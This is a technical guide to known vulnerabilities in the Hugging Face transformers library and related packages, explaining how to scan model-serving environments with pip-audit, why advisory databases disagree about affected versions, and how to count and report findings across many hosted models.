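In December 2025, several flaws in these scripts became public through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that pays researchers for vulnerability reports. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-216* (2025) describes one in the script for HuBERT, a speech model. The script's `convert_config` function executed text from the checkpoint as Python code without checking it. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-214* and *PYSEC-2025-215* describe the same error in the scripts for two other speech models, SEW and SEW-D. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-217* (2025), the script for X-CLIP, a video model,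 instead loads saved data unsafely. In each case, an attacker has to persuade someone to convert a malicious checkpoint.

No source names a version that fixes the HuBERT flaw. OSV ends its affected range at 4.57.0, while Snyk, a security company, lists every version as affected. Snyk says the maintainers of transformers rejected the report, and it refers readers to the project's security policy. The maintainers' position is reasonable because checkpoints in other formats are often pickle files, which can run code when a script opens them, so converting a stranger's checkpoint often carries that risk even without the error in `convert_config`. Still, an engineer might reasonably expect a conversion script not to execute text from a configuration, and the fix would be small.

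The ZDI reports also include flaws in loading ordinary model files. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-212* (2025) covers Transformer-XL, an older language model, and gives 4.54.1 as the last affected version. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-218* covers the weights of GLM4, a more recent model. Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities* lists a report about model files with the same note that the maintainers rejected it, and again lists no fixed version. Some of these findings will probably remain even after operators install every available upgrade.

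Many servers may not contain the conversion scripts. Miggo's *CVE-2024-11394* attributes the fix for the 2024 Trax flaw to version 4.48.0, in which the developers removed conversion scripts from the package that pip installs. If later releases also left them out, a server that installed 4.57.0 with pip would not have the HuBERT script, and only a copy of the full source code would. Searching the installed `transformers` folder for files whose names begin with `convert_` shows whether the scripts are there.

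### Slow regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern for finding text, such as "a word followed by digits". Some patterns can match the same text in many ways, and when a match nearly succeeds, Python tries all of them before giving up. In the worst patterns, each additional character doubles the number of attempts, so 30 characters can require about a billion. An attacker who can supply the text can keep a processor fully busy with one short request. The attacker cannot read data or run code this way, but the service may stop responding to other users.

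GitLab lists eleven of these flaws for 2025. They need different kinds of text, and only some are open to an ordinary user of a hosted model:

| Vulnerable part of transformers | Text an attacker must control | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MarianTokenizer`, for translation models | Text to translate | 4.52.4 | 4.53.0 |
| `EnglishNormalizer`, which rewrites numbers | Text with long runs of digits | Up to 4.52.4 | 4.53.0 |
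| `DonutProcessor`, for reading documents | The model's output for a document | Up to 4.51.3 | 4.52.1 |
| Conversion of TensorFlow weight names | Names inside a weights file | Up to 4.51.3 | 4.53.0 |
| `get_configuration_file()` | File names in a model repository | 4.49.0 | 4.51.0 |
| `get_imports()` | Custom model code | 4.49.0 | 4.51.0 |
| `AdamWeightDecay`, used in training | Patterns in the training settings | Before 4.53.0 | 4.53.0 |
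| `preprocess_string()`, used in tests | Text passed to a testing function | Before 4.50.0 | 4.50.0 |

If the table lists a single affected version, the advisory lists only that one, but earlier versions probably contain the same code. The remaining three vulnerabilities are in the command-line chat program, the GPT-NeoX-Japanese tokenizer and the code that cleans up the output of Nougat, a model that reads scientific papers.

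A public translation service that runs a Marian model on transformers 4.52.4 is exposed to the `MarianTokenizer` flaw, because any user can send it text. A server that only sorts images also has `MarianTokenizer` installed but never runs it. Versions 4.53.0 and later fix all eight flaws in the table, so an operator doesn't need to move to transformers 5 to get the fixes.

Another 2025 flaw matters to services that let users submit links. Up to version 4.49.0, transformers checked only the start of an address to decide whether a link led to YouTube. According to GitLab, an attacker could write an address that passed this check but led to a different site.

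### No fixes from 2026 in transformers 4

Version 5 releases fix all four transformers flaws disclosed in 2026, but no 4.x release includes any of these fixes. According to Hugging Face's list of releases, the last 4.x version was 4.57.6 on 16 January 2026, almost seven weeks before 5.3.0. The notes in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.6* list one change, a correction for Qwen models. All the September and October 2026 releases in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) belong to version 5.

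The old series is unlikely to get its own fix. Chainguard, which maintains hardened images, packages transformers 4.56, and its entry for CVE-2026-4372, *CGA-859v-h262-4284*, gives the status as "Fix not planned". Chainguard explains that Hugging Face no longer supports 4.56 and that the patch does not apply cleanly to the older code.

The following table shows which versions contain each flaw. It uses the dates the vulnerable code entered the library, where these are known, instead of the wider ranges in some databases.

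| transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | CVE-2026-5241 | CVE-2026-80047 | CVE-2026-1839 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.36.2 | No | No | No | With PyTorch below 2.6 |
| 4.55.4 | No | Yes | No | With PyTorch below 2.6 |
| 4.57.6 | With `kernels` | Yes | Yes | With PyTorch below 2.6 |
| 5.2.0 | With `kernels` | Yes | If the caller requests custom generation | No |
| 5.3.0 | No | Yes | If the caller requests custom generation | No |
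| 5.5.0 | No | No | If the caller requests custom generation | No |
| 5.17.0 | No | No | No | No |

The last 4.x release has all four flaws, while 4.36.2, from December 2023, has at most one. The older version is still not a safe choice, because it contains the `load_repo_checkpoint()` flaw from 2024 and many of the slow regular expressions. Security fixes also continued after version 5.17.0. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists a security patch, 5.22.2, from 6 November, which strengthens the restrictions on Jinja, the template language that many models use to format conversations.

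### Exposure by type of use

The risk a vulnerable version poses to a service depends mostly on what the service loads. In the table below, a "fixed trusted model" comes from a source the operator trusts and has its files pinned to a commit. If the files aren't pinned, the second column doesn't apply.

| Class of flaw | Serving a fixed trusted model | Loading models chosen by users | Training | Converting checkpoints |
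|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration that runs code | No | Yes | If the starting model comes from a stranger | If the script loads a stranger's configuration through transformers |
| Files saved before consent | No | Yes on 4.57.x; on 5.x if the service requests custom generation | If the starting model comes from a stranger, with the same limits | Rarely |
| `torch.load` flaw in PyTorch | No | If the model has pickle files | If any weights or checkpoints come from a stranger | Yes, for pickle files |
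| `Trainer` flaw | No | No | When resuming from a stranger's checkpoint on PyTorch below 2.6 | No |
| Code injection in conversion scripts | No | No | No | Yes, with the affected scripts |
| Slow regular expressions | If users' text reaches an affected component | Yes | If a stranger controls the settings | If weight names come from a stranger's TensorFlow file |

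## Scanning a model's environment with pip-audit

pip-audit is a free command-line program that lists the packages in a Python environment and looks up each one in an advisory database. An operator can check two packages against published version ranges by hand, but a model server usually has dozens, and databases keep adding advisories for old versions. pip-audit is a PyPA project, and the security firm Trail of Bits helps maintain it with support from Google. Version 2.10.1 came out in June 2026.

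### The steps of a scan

```
1. List every package with its exact version. Read the versions from
   the installed environment or a lock file, or resolve a requirements
   file to find them.
2. For each package, send the name and version to an advisory service.
3. Receive the advisories whose affected range includes that version.
4. Drop withdrawn advisories and merge those that share an alias.
5. Print one row for each remaining advisory, and list skipped packages.
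6. Exit with code 1 if there is at least one row, otherwise with code 0.
```

Step 3 matches packages to advisories by version number only. In OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), the advisory for the `torch.load` flaw CVE-2025-32434, the affected range starts at 0 and ends just before the fixed version, 2.6.0, so it includes PyTorch 2.5.1. Some advisories instead give the last affected version, which is included in the range.

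Automated builds normally stop when a command ends with any exit code except 0, and pip-audit has no option to suppress its exit code. The documentation on PyPI suggests `pip-audit || true` for teams that want the build to continue anyway, but a build with that line succeeds whatever the scan finds. A code of 1 can also mean that the scan itself failed, for instance because the network was down. According to pip-audit's change log, the `--output` option does not leave an empty report file after such a failure, so a build script can tell a failed scan from one that found vulnerabilities by checking whether the file exists.

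pip-audit can return an exit code of 0 without checking every package, because by default it skips packages it cannot look up. It often skips PyTorch, which many images install from PyTorch's own download site, where version numbers have a suffix for the graphics-card software, such as `2.1.2+cu121`. PyPI has no release with that number, so a scan with the default service lists PyTorch as skipped. The `--strict` option makes the whole scan fail instead. To check PyTorch, an operator can put `torch==2.1.2` in a separate requirements file and scan that.

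By default, pip-audit lists only packages with findings and any it skipped. With `-f json`, it lists every package it examined. Anyone checking later whether a scan covered transformers needs the JSON report. They also need the exact command, because `--ignore-vuln` removes chosen findings from the result.

### Choosing what to scan

| Input | Command | Versions tested | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
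| Installed environment | `pip-audit` | Those installed now | For a running service or a finished image |
| Requirements file | `pip-audit -r requirements.txt` | Those pip would choose today | Before building a new environment |
| Lock file | `pip-audit --locked .` | Those in the lock file | After each change to the lock file |
| Fully pinned file | `pip-audit --no-deps -r requirements.txt` | Those in the file | For a package list exported from a server |

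For a service already in use, the installed environment is the best input because it contains the versions that the service loads. A copy of pip-audit installed for the whole machine may scan the machine's general Python packages instead of the environment the model runs in. Running it as `python -m pip_audit` with the server's own Python avoids this.

That is not always possible, because pip-audit needs Python 3.10 or newer and many older images have 3.8 or 3.9. Installing a scanner on a production server also adds packages to the environment under examination. In both cases an operator can export the package list and scan it on another machine:

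```
# on the server
pip list --format=freeze > installed.txt

# on another machine
pip-audit --no-deps --disable-pip -r installed.txt
```

`pip freeze` is less suitable here because it can write a file path or web address instead of a version for packages that did not come from an index. pip-audit skips such lines when it runs with `--no-deps`.

The `--no-deps` option stops pip-audit from resolving dependencies, and the scan fails if any line lacks an exact pin. The scan does not check that the list is complete, so MLflow's three-pin file for the scikit-learn model would pass the pin check even though it omits numpy and scipy.

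pip-audit added support for lock files in version 2.9.0. *Announcement*, the post that introduced it, explains that `--locked` makes pip-audit read files in the standard `pylock.toml` format. Without that option, `pip-audit .` reads `pyproject.toml`, where developers usually list only direct dependencies, often as version ranges. Users of other lock file formats have to convert their files first. Pipenv, for example, can export its locked versions to a requirements file.

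### Why a loose requirements file can give the wrong answer

If a requirements file contains version ranges, pip-audit resolves them to the versions pip would choose on the day of the scan, which may differ from the versions pip installed when someone built the running service.

The summary demo in the sample inventory runs transformers 5.2.0, but its requirements file specifies `transformers>=4.44`. If its owner scans the file in December 2026 and nothing else in it limits transformers to an older version, pip selects a release from that autumn, such as 5.23.0, and pip-audit reports none of the flaws fixed since 5.2.0. The result is correct for a server built that day, but it misses CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-5241, which still affect the running server.

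The machine that runs the scan can also affect the results. Packages may require different dependencies on Windows and Linux, and new releases often drop support for old Python versions. A laptop with Python 3.13 may therefore get newer packages than a server with Python 3.10.

Scanning a requirements file before a build is still useful because it shows whether the newest permitted versions have known vulnerabilities. If they do, the operator can change the file before deployment.

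### PyPI, OSV and ecosyste.ms

pip-audit can query three advisory services, and the `-s` option selects one. The default is PyPI. According to PyPI's *JSON API*, a request for one release of a package returns its known vulnerabilities with their identifiers, aliases and fixed versions. The answer also shows whether the source has withdrawn an advisory.

PyPI gets these advisories from OSV, which combines several databases. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* lists GitHub's and PyPA's among them. With `-s osv`, pip-audit queries OSV directly. According to NewReleases' *pypi pip-audit 2.10.0*, version 2.10.0 added `--osv-url`, which lets organisations query their own copy of OSV, including any private advisories they have added. The same release added `-s esms`, which queries ecosyste.ms, a separate project that indexes open-source packages.

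The first two services, PyPI and OSV, should agree because they share their data, but copying between them has failed in the past. Lightrun's *Automatically audit packages using both osv and pypi* reproduces a 2022 complaint from a team that ran pip-audit every day. PyPI, the default, reported no problems, while OSV had an advisory for django-celery-results, one of the team's packages. PyPI later received an incomplete version of the advisory. In December 2022, juspence's *Inconsistent GHSA reports a fixed-in version in OSV but not in PyPI* showed that OSV gave 2.4.0 as the fixed version and PyPI gave none. PyPI's developers found that their software had not stored later changes to an advisory's fixed versions, and corrected this in January 2023.

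The default service, PyPI, is good enough for routine scans, and it is the only one that can fully verify hashes, the checksums that some requirements files list for each package. A second run with `-s osv` takes little time and is worthwhile when a finding has no fixed version. Agreement between PyPI and OSV is weak confirmation, however, because an error in OSV's data will normally appear in both.

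### Example: a server from December 2023

A small model server has these two pins, both from the end of 2023:

```
torch==2.1.2
transformers==4.36.2
```

In pip-audit's output format, seven of the advisories that OSV listed for these versions on 5 December 2026 look like this:

```
Name         Version ID              Fix Versions
------------ ------- --------------- ------------
torch        2.1.2   PYSEC-2024-251  2.2.0
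torch        2.1.2   PYSEC-2025-41   2.6.0
torch        2.1.2   PYSEC-2025-204  2.9.0
transformers 4.36.2  PYSEC-2025-212
transformers 4.36.2  PYSEC-2026-1978 4.38.0
transformers 4.36.2  PYSEC-2026-2288 5.0.0
transformers 4.36.2  PYSEC-2026-2289 5.3.0
```

A full scan would print more rows for these two packages, as well as rows for their dependencies. The output has no severity column. The `--aliases` option adds the CVE and GHSA numbers, which help because the year in a PYSEC number can be misleading. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1978* (2026) appeared in July 2026, but its alias is CVE-2024-3568, the two-year-old flaw in `load_repo_checkpoint()`.

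The last column gives the version that fixes each finding, so PyTorch 2.9.0 and transformers 5.3.0 would clear all seven rows. It does not show whether those versions have other vulnerabilities. OSV's affected range for CVE-2026-80047 includes transformers 5.3.0 but not 4.36.2, so upgrading the old server would add a finding. It makes sense to scan a test file listing the intended versions before upgrading.

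#### The row without a fixed version

PYSEC-2025-212, the Transformer-XL flaw, has an empty cell because the advisory names no fixed version, only 4.54.1 as the last affected one. If the operator upgrades to 4.55.0, the row disappears, although nobody has recorded a fix. Version 4.54.1 may just be the newest one that the person reporting the flaw had tested. The same applies to PYSEC-2025-218, the flaw in loading GLM4 weights, where OSV ends the affected range at 4.57.1. A server on 4.57.6 gets no finding for it but may still have the vulnerable code.

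Some teams want a build to fail only when a fix is available. pip-audit has no option for this, but its documentation gives a short script that looks for fixed versions in the JSON report. With that script, a server would pass every time if its only findings, like PYSEC-2025-212, listed no fixed version.

#### Rows that may not apply

Three of the other rows show how a match on version numbers can mislead.

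- OSV's *PYSEC-2025-204* (2025) describes unexpected behaviour in PyTorch 2.8.0 when a program combines two particular functions. The text mentions no other version, yet the range covers everything before 2.9.0.
- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026) is the `Trainer` flaw, which is dangerous only with PyTorch versions before 2.6. That condition holds on this server. But the advisory's range refers to transformers alone, so a server with transformers 4.36.2 and PyTorch 2.6.0 would get the same row.
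- PYSEC-2026-2289 is CVE-2026-4372, a false alarm on this server if Pluto Security has dated the flaw correctly.

PyTorch's advisories often give too wide a range of affected versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-210* (2025) describes a crash in versions 2.5 and 2.7.1, but its range has no lower limit. GCVE's *PYSEC-2025-189* (2025) mentions only the build "2.6.0-cu124" in its text, but its range also has no lower limit, and it ends at that build number, which does not match any release on PyPI.

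PyPA attributes such errors to how its advisory database is compiled. Much of the database comes from the NVD's list of CVEs, whose entries often describe the affected software in free text. A program uses rules of thumb to work out which Python package and versions each entry refers to, and people review a small part of the results. Anyone can propose a correction to the database, and corrections benefit every user of the scanner. Until the entry is corrected, an operator who has confirmed a false alarm can hide it with `--ignore-vuln`, followed by the PYSEC, CVE or GHSA ID.

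### What pip-audit does not protect against

Scanning a requirements file can be dangerous. pip-audit finds out which packages the file needs by running `pip install` in a temporary environment, according to the copy of its source code on Gemfury, a package host. Some packages run their own code while pip prepares or installs them, so a malicious package could take over the machine running the scan. The temporary environment only prevents conflicts with other Python packages and does not contain an attack. According to the documentation on PyPI, `pip-audit -r` is therefore equivalent to `pip install -r`.

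Someone reviewing a stranger's model could easily make this mistake by downloading the repository and scanning its `requirements.txt` as a precaution. If the file pins every package to an exact version, `--no-deps --disable-pip` makes pip-audit look up the listed versions without calling pip. Otherwise, the scan should run in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or access keys.

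pip-audit also does not detect malicious packages. It finds flaws that someone has already reported, so a new package that steals passwords and has a name resembling `transformers` will usually pass with exit code 0.

pip-audit also does not analyse code. It therefore reports the `MarianTokenizer` vulnerability for an image-sorting server on transformers 4.52.4, even if the server never uses that class. It also does not report vulnerabilities in framework code that a developer has copied into a project.

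### Flaws in libraries inside Python packages

Many Python packages contain compiled libraries written in other languages. OpenCV, a widely used package for processing images and video, includes a copy of FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. `pip list` shows OpenCV's version but not FFmpeg's. The pip-audit documentation warns that the tool's advisory sources are unlikely to cover such libraries, since a library's version is hard to infer from the version of the Python package that contains it.

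GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2 February 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in the serving framework vLLM. Anyone who could send a video link to a vulnerable server could run commands on it, and a standard vLLM installation does not require users to log in. The attack combined a vLLM error message that revealed a memory address with a JPEG 2000 decoder that wrote beyond the memory reserved for it.

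The decoder was not part of vLLM. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) traces it through three levels:

```
vLLM 0.8.3 to 0.14.0
└── OpenCV 4.x
    └── FFmpeg 5.1.x, with the vulnerable decoder
```

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* confirms the link to OpenCV and FFmpeg and gives vLLM 0.14.1 as the fixed version. The OSV advisory lists `vllm` as the only affected package, which leads to different results for three servers with the same copy of FFmpeg:

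| Server | Finding from this advisory | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.13.0 with a model that accepts video | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM 0.13.0 with a text-only model | Yes | No, the advisory exempts servers without a video model |
| A video classifier that uses OpenCV without vLLM | No | Perhaps not, because the vulnerable decoder is there |

The third server may be harder to attack because it lacks vLLM's error message. But a harmful video could still crash it or do worse, and this advisory gives its operator no warning. vLLM's users got a finding only because researchers had shown that the flaw could be exploited through vLLM and the resulting advisory named vLLM as a package.

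### What OSV-Scanner and image scanners add

OSV-Scanner, a program from the OSV project, uses the same database but accepts more kinds of input. According to OSV, it reads various lock files, images built on Debian Linux, and software bills of materials (SBOMs). It can therefore find vulnerabilities in Debian's system packages, which pip-audit does not examine.

pip-audit can save its package list as an SBOM with `-f cyclonedx-json`, and OSV-Scanner can recheck that file daily against new advisories without access to the server. This suits models that rarely change, as long as someone replaces the SBOM after every rebuild.

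Image scanners such as Trivy and Grype list the system packages and Python packages they find in a finished image, including Python packages in a second environment that a single run of pip-audit would miss. They are a good choice for prebuilt cloud images, whose contents the operator did not select.

These scanners also depend mainly on package names and versions. If FFmpeg came from Debian, the system's package list includes it, but a copy inside OpenCV's Python package has no entry there. A search by file name does find such copies:

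```
find / -name "libavcodec*" 2>/dev/null
```

`libavcodec` is FFmpeg's main decoding library. A file with `.so.59` in its name belongs to the FFmpeg 5 series, which includes the vulnerable 5.1 versions. Its folder usually shows which Python package installed it.

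## Counting findings across many models

pip-audit examines one environment at a time, but a hosting company may run hundreds of models from a handful of images. Someone who reports on all of them has to combine the results, and the total depends heavily on what they choose to count.

### One host, several totals

Suppose a hypothetical host runs 120 models on three images: 70 on transformers 4.36.2, 35 on 4.57.6 and 15 on 5.6.0. Its security team is checking for three flaws from 2026 and takes the affected version ranges from OSV for CVE-2026-4372, GitLab for CVE-2026-5241 and CERT/CC for CVE-2026-80047.

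| Flaw | Published range | Models on 4.36.2 | Models on 4.57.6 | Models on 5.6.0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Before 5.3.0 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 105 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Before 5.5.0 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 105 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| All three | | 140 | 105 | 15 | 260 |

If the team scans each model's environment separately, it gets 260 findings. It could instead scan each image once and get six: two for the oldest image, three for the middle one and one for the newest. Multiplying each image's count by the number of models on it gives 260 again, provided that no model installs extra packages at startup.

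| What the team counts | Total | Question the number answers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, with one scan per model | 260 | How often does a known flaw occur across all the services? |
| Findings, with one scan per image | 6 | How many scanner results does someone have to review? |
| Models with at least one finding | 120 | How many services may be at risk, and whose owners need to know? |
| Distinct CVEs | 3 | How many flaws does the team have to understand? |
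| Affected transformers versions | 3 | Which versions should the host stop using? |
| Images to rebuild | 3 | How much rebuilding and testing is ahead? |

The last three totals are equal only because of how this host is set up. If every model had its own image, there would be 120 images to rebuild, but still 260 findings and three CVEs. If the host instead put another 100 models on the 4.36.2 image, it would gain 200 findings but no new CVEs or images to rebuild. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to fix them, and it makes large hosts look careless next to small ones.

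### Correcting the ranges

At least 70 of the 260 findings are false. Red Hat says the LightGlue code behind CVE-2026-5241 first appeared in version 4.53.0, but the published range also includes every earlier version. The 70 models on 4.36.2 therefore don't have this flaw, which leaves 190 findings.

The same 70 models also match CVE-2026-4372, whose vulnerable code Pluto Security dates to version 4.56.0. Removing these matches leaves 120 findings. The news report *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives the same starting version, but it relays Pluto Security's disclosure, so it is not independent support. The attack depends on downloading a kernel, which transformers could not do before version 4.50.0. Version 4.36.2 is more than a year older than that, so these matches are false even if Pluto Security is wrong about the exact release.

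The team can check both corrections by searching the 4.36.2 image for the code itself:

```
find / -path "*transformers*" \
  \( -name "hub_kernels.py" -o -name "*lightglue*" \) 2>/dev/null
```

`hub_kernels.py` contains the code that downloads kernels. If the command prints nothing, the image has neither that code nor LightGlue, which settles 140 findings with one search.

The corrections reduce the number of affected models from 120 to 50 and the number of images to rebuild from three to two, but the number of CVEs is still three. They also change which image a team would rebuild first if it started with the one that has the most findings. By the published ranges, that is the 4.36.2 image, with more than half of all findings. In the corrected count, the 4.36.2 image has none, and the 4.57.6 image has 105 of the 120 findings.

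The 4.36.2 image still needs an upgrade because of flaws outside this count. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1980* (2026), for example, describes the slow regular expression in `AdamWeightDecay`, which affects versions before 4.53.0.

Checking for the optional `kernels` package could lower the total further. CVE-2026-4372 requires that package, so if the 4.57.6 image doesn't contain it, another 35 findings disappear and 85 remain. In version 5.6.0, CVE-2026-80047 requires the service to request custom generation code. Whether it does depends on how the service uses the library and can change without a rebuild, so this condition fits better in a risk assessment than in a count of what is installed.

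Even a correct total can hide an improvement. Suppose the host moves all 105 older models to its existing 5.6.0 image. This removes CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-5241, which let an attacker run code, from every model. But the corrected total stays at 120 because all 120 models still have CVE-2026-80047, the milder flaw that saves unwanted files. A report that lists each CVE separately would show the improvement.

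### When databases disagree about a version

The databases' ranges for CVE-2026-5241 differ because the original CVE description mentions only version 5.2.0, and each database interpreted that in its own way.

| Source | Affected versions | Matching models on the invented host |
|---|---|---|
| OSV, entry converted from the CVE record | 5.2.0 only | 0 |
| OSV, entry from PyPA's database | Up to and including 5.2.0 | 105 |
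| GitLab | Before 5.5.0 | 105 |
| Red Hat | 4.53.0 until the fix in 5.5.0 | 35 |

The entry that OSV converted from the CVE record refers to the library's Git repository instead of its PyPI package, so a scanner that looks up Python packages would normally ignore it. A tool that does use the entry would miss all 35 models with the flaw.

PyPA's entry and GitLab's give the same total here only because the host has no models on 5.3.0 or 5.4.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), which reproduces PyPA's entry, lists 5.2.0 as the last affected version and gives no fixed version. If the host upgraded its two older images to 5.3.0, which fixes CVE-2026-4372, a count based on PyPA's entry would show no findings for CVE-2026-5241. A count based on GitLab's range would still show 105, which would be correct because CVE-2026-5241 wasn't fixed until 5.5.0.

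When an advisory entry omits the fixed version, the team can also undercount the findings that an upgrade would fix. PyPA's entry for CVE-2026-5241 lists no fixed version, so the team would report its 105 findings as having no fix. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-80047 likewise lists 5.16.1 as the last affected version but doesn't list 5.17.0 as the fix. Based on these entries, only the 105 findings for CVE-2026-4372 appear fixable, although upgrading to 5.17.0 would clear all 260.

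Disagreement is greater over the flaws in the conversion scripts. For the one in the script for the speech model SEW, the host could report any of these totals:

| Source | Affected versions | Matching models |
|---|---|---|
| OSV, entry converted from the CVE record | 4.57.0 only | 0 |
| OSV, entry from PyPA's database | Up to and including 4.57.0 | 70 |
| Snyk | All versions | 120 |

The figure of zero comes from OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025), and the figure of 70 from the PyPA entry that OSV lists as PYSEC-2025-214. Snyk's *transformers@5.6.1* lists three flaws in the `convert_config` function. It doesn't name the models, but they are evidently SEW, SEW-D and HuBERT, the three for which OSV has entries on `convert_config` flaws.

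A host that upgraded from 4.57.0 to 4.57.1 would have three fewer findings per model, one for each speech-model flaw, although nobody has recorded a fix in 4.57.1. OSV ends the affected range for the X-CLIP script at 5.0.0rc0, a test release of version 5. The 35 models on 4.57.6 therefore match the X-CLIP flaw but none of the speech-model flaws, even though all four entries date from the same day in December 2025.

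Snyk's approach avoids such unexplained disappearances but produces findings that no upgrade can remove. Its page lists seven flaws as affecting every version and having no fix, which would add 840 findings to the invented host. Transformers' maintainers rejected all seven reports, four of them explicitly as outside the scope of their bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of security flaws. With the same software, a host could reach zero findings under OSV's version ranges but never under Snyk's.

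The pip package dropped its conversion scripts in version 4.48.0, so the two newer images probably don't contain the script with the SEW flaw. That, rather than the range, is why 70 may be close to the correct count for this flaw.

### Counting one flaw twice

A single flaw often has several database entries, so adding up entries counts it more than once. Corgea, which sells code-scanning software, gives a total of 56 advisories and 56 vulnerabilities on its *transformers* page, but the list contains only 32 different CVE numbers, 24 of which appear twice. CVE-2026-5241 appears with severity scores of both 8.0 and 9.6 out of 10, so a tally by severity would count it as both high and critical.

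Scanners avoid this by comparing aliases. In February 2022, pip-audit's developers changed the program to merge results that share an identifier, even if only one entry lists the other as an alias. They also combined the alias lists of merged entries. If a PYSEC entry and a GHSA entry both list the same CVE, pip-audit prints one row.

Merging findings by alias works only if the databases have recorded the identifiers as aliases. The pip-audit documentation on PyPI includes two findings for Flask 0.5, CVE-2018-1000656 and CVE-2019-1010083. Both involve excessive memory use when Flask decodes JSON data, and according to its description, the 2019 entry may overlap with the 2018 one. Neither lists the other as an alias, so pip-audit reports two vulnerabilities where there may be only one.

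The opposite mistake is to merge entries because they describe the same kind of error, which can happen when people match them by CWE number, a classification of weakness types. The SEW, SEW-D and HuBERT scripts contain the same programming error, but they are three different files, and fixing one does not fix the other two. GitLab's *Vulnerability deduplication process* excludes CWE numbers from its comparison for this reason.

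GitLab merges two findings only if they share an identifier, a location and a scan type. For an image scan, the location is the image's name, so a flaw in three images counts three times. A lock file scan is a different type, so its findings stay separate. If the invented host ran both scans, GitLab would show 12 findings instead of the six that either scan would produce alone.

### Totals that rise while the software stays the same

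Suppose the host has not changed its three images since early May 2026. By the published ranges, its total was zero until 24 May, when CVE-2026-4372 became public and added 105 findings. CVE-2026-5241 raised the total to 210 on 3 June, and CVE-2026-80047 raised it to 260 on 1 September. The images already contained all three flaws in early May, although someone looking only at the totals might conclude that the host's security had worsened over the summer.

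Correcting the range of affected versions can also change the total. The first version of CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. The revision of 24 September does not change this host's total, because both ranges include 4.57.6 and 5.6.0. If the 70 oldest models had been on 4.55.4, however, they would have matched the original range but not the revised one, and the host's total for this flaw would have dropped from 120 to 50 without the host changing anything.

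Some late entries describe flaws that were already known. GitHub published its entry for the slow regular expression in `get_imports()`, OSV's *GHSA-jjph-296x-mrcr* (2025), on 7 July 2025. PyPA's entry for the same flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1985* (2026), followed exactly a year later. The `AdamWeightDecay` entry, PYSEC-2026-1980, is timestamped nine seconds later, which suggests a bulk import. A team that counted only PyPA's entries would have gained 70 findings that day from `AdamWeightDecay` alone, for a flaw that already had a CVE number from 2025.

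A scanner that merges aliases would report the same total but might list the vulnerability under a different identifier from then on. If the team compares its June and August reports by identifier, the vulnerability will seem to have been fixed under its GHSA number and to be new under its PYSEC number. Comparing by CVE number avoids this.

Publication dates are also unreliable for reconstructing past totals. PYSEC-2026-2290 is dated 3 June but has a higher number than PYSEC-2026-1985, which is dated 7 July. PyPA probably added PYSEC-2026-2290 in July and copied the date from the CVE record. A team can be sure what its scanner would have shown in June only if it saved the results then.

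### A count that another person can reproduce

Someone else can repeat a count if its author records the choices behind it. For the invented host, a short file is enough:

```
Unit         one CVE in one model's environment
Scope        transformers only: CVE-2026-4372, CVE-2026-5241,
             CVE-2026-80047
Inventory    120 of 120 models, 3 images, versions read 5 Dec 2026
Ranges       OSV for 4372, GitLab for 5241, CERT/CC for 80047,
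             copies in advisories/2026-12-05/
Duplicates   merge entries that share a CVE, PYSEC or GHSA number
Raw total    260
Corrections  -70  CVE-2026-5241 on 4.36.2
                  code entered in 4.53.0 (Red Hat)
             -70  CVE-2026-4372 on 4.36.2
                  code entered in 4.56.0 (Pluto Security)
Total        120
```

Without the scope line, a reader might take "120 findings" for everything wrong with the host, but a full scan would find more. For example, Corgea's list includes another flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-9856, in which chat template names can cause the library to write files to arbitrary locations when it saves a model.

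Reporting the raw total next to the corrected one lets readers undo any correction they reject. Each correction needs a named source or a check that others can repeat, such as the file search above. Each should also apply to only one CVE and one version. Using `--ignore-vuln CVE-2026-4372` in every scan to remove the false matches on 4.36.2 would also hide the 35 findings on 4.57.6.

The team should save the advisories as well as the scanner's output. pip-audit's JSON report gives each finding's identifiers, description and fixed versions, but not the affected range, so a reader could not tell from it why version 4.36.2 matched. If the totals come from a scanner, the team should also record the scanner's version, the exact command and the advisory service in the file.

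Models that nobody could scan and packages that the scanner skipped need separate lines in the count. Counting a skipped copy of PyTorch as zero findings would make the host look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Findings without a fixed version are also best listed separately, with a note on whether anyone has checked for a fix elsewhere.

To compare findings from two dates, the team can check the old inventory against the new advisories. Suppose that, using the published ranges, it counted 210 findings in August and 155 in October, after moving the 35 models on 4.57.6 to 5.17.0 in September. The count fell by 55, but the August inventory has 260 findings when checked against October's advisories, so newly published information added 50 and the upgrade removed 105.

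## Grading the findings

A team with 120 findings has to decide which to fix first. A count doesn't help because it gives every finding equal weight, and pip-audit helps little because its output doesn't include severity.

### Why pip-audit shows no severity

Users have asked for severities since at least December 2021, when StefanFl (2021), in *Make more information available in the reports*, requested them along with references and aliases. The developers added aliases. In July 2023 another user raised severities again, and a maintainer replied with several objections:

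- pip-audit passes on what its advisory services supply, and at the time neither PyPI nor OSV supplied severities.
- Taking them from a further database would mean choosing between records that may contradict each other.
- A single number ignores context. A flaw scored 2 might deserve a 9 in one program, and a flaw scored 9 might deserve a 2 in another.
- Treating unscored flaws as severe, as the user had suggested, would teach people to ignore warnings.
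- Visible scores would reward exaggeration. The maintainer pointed to a slow regular expression that had a score of 7.5 although an attacker would gain almost nothing from it.

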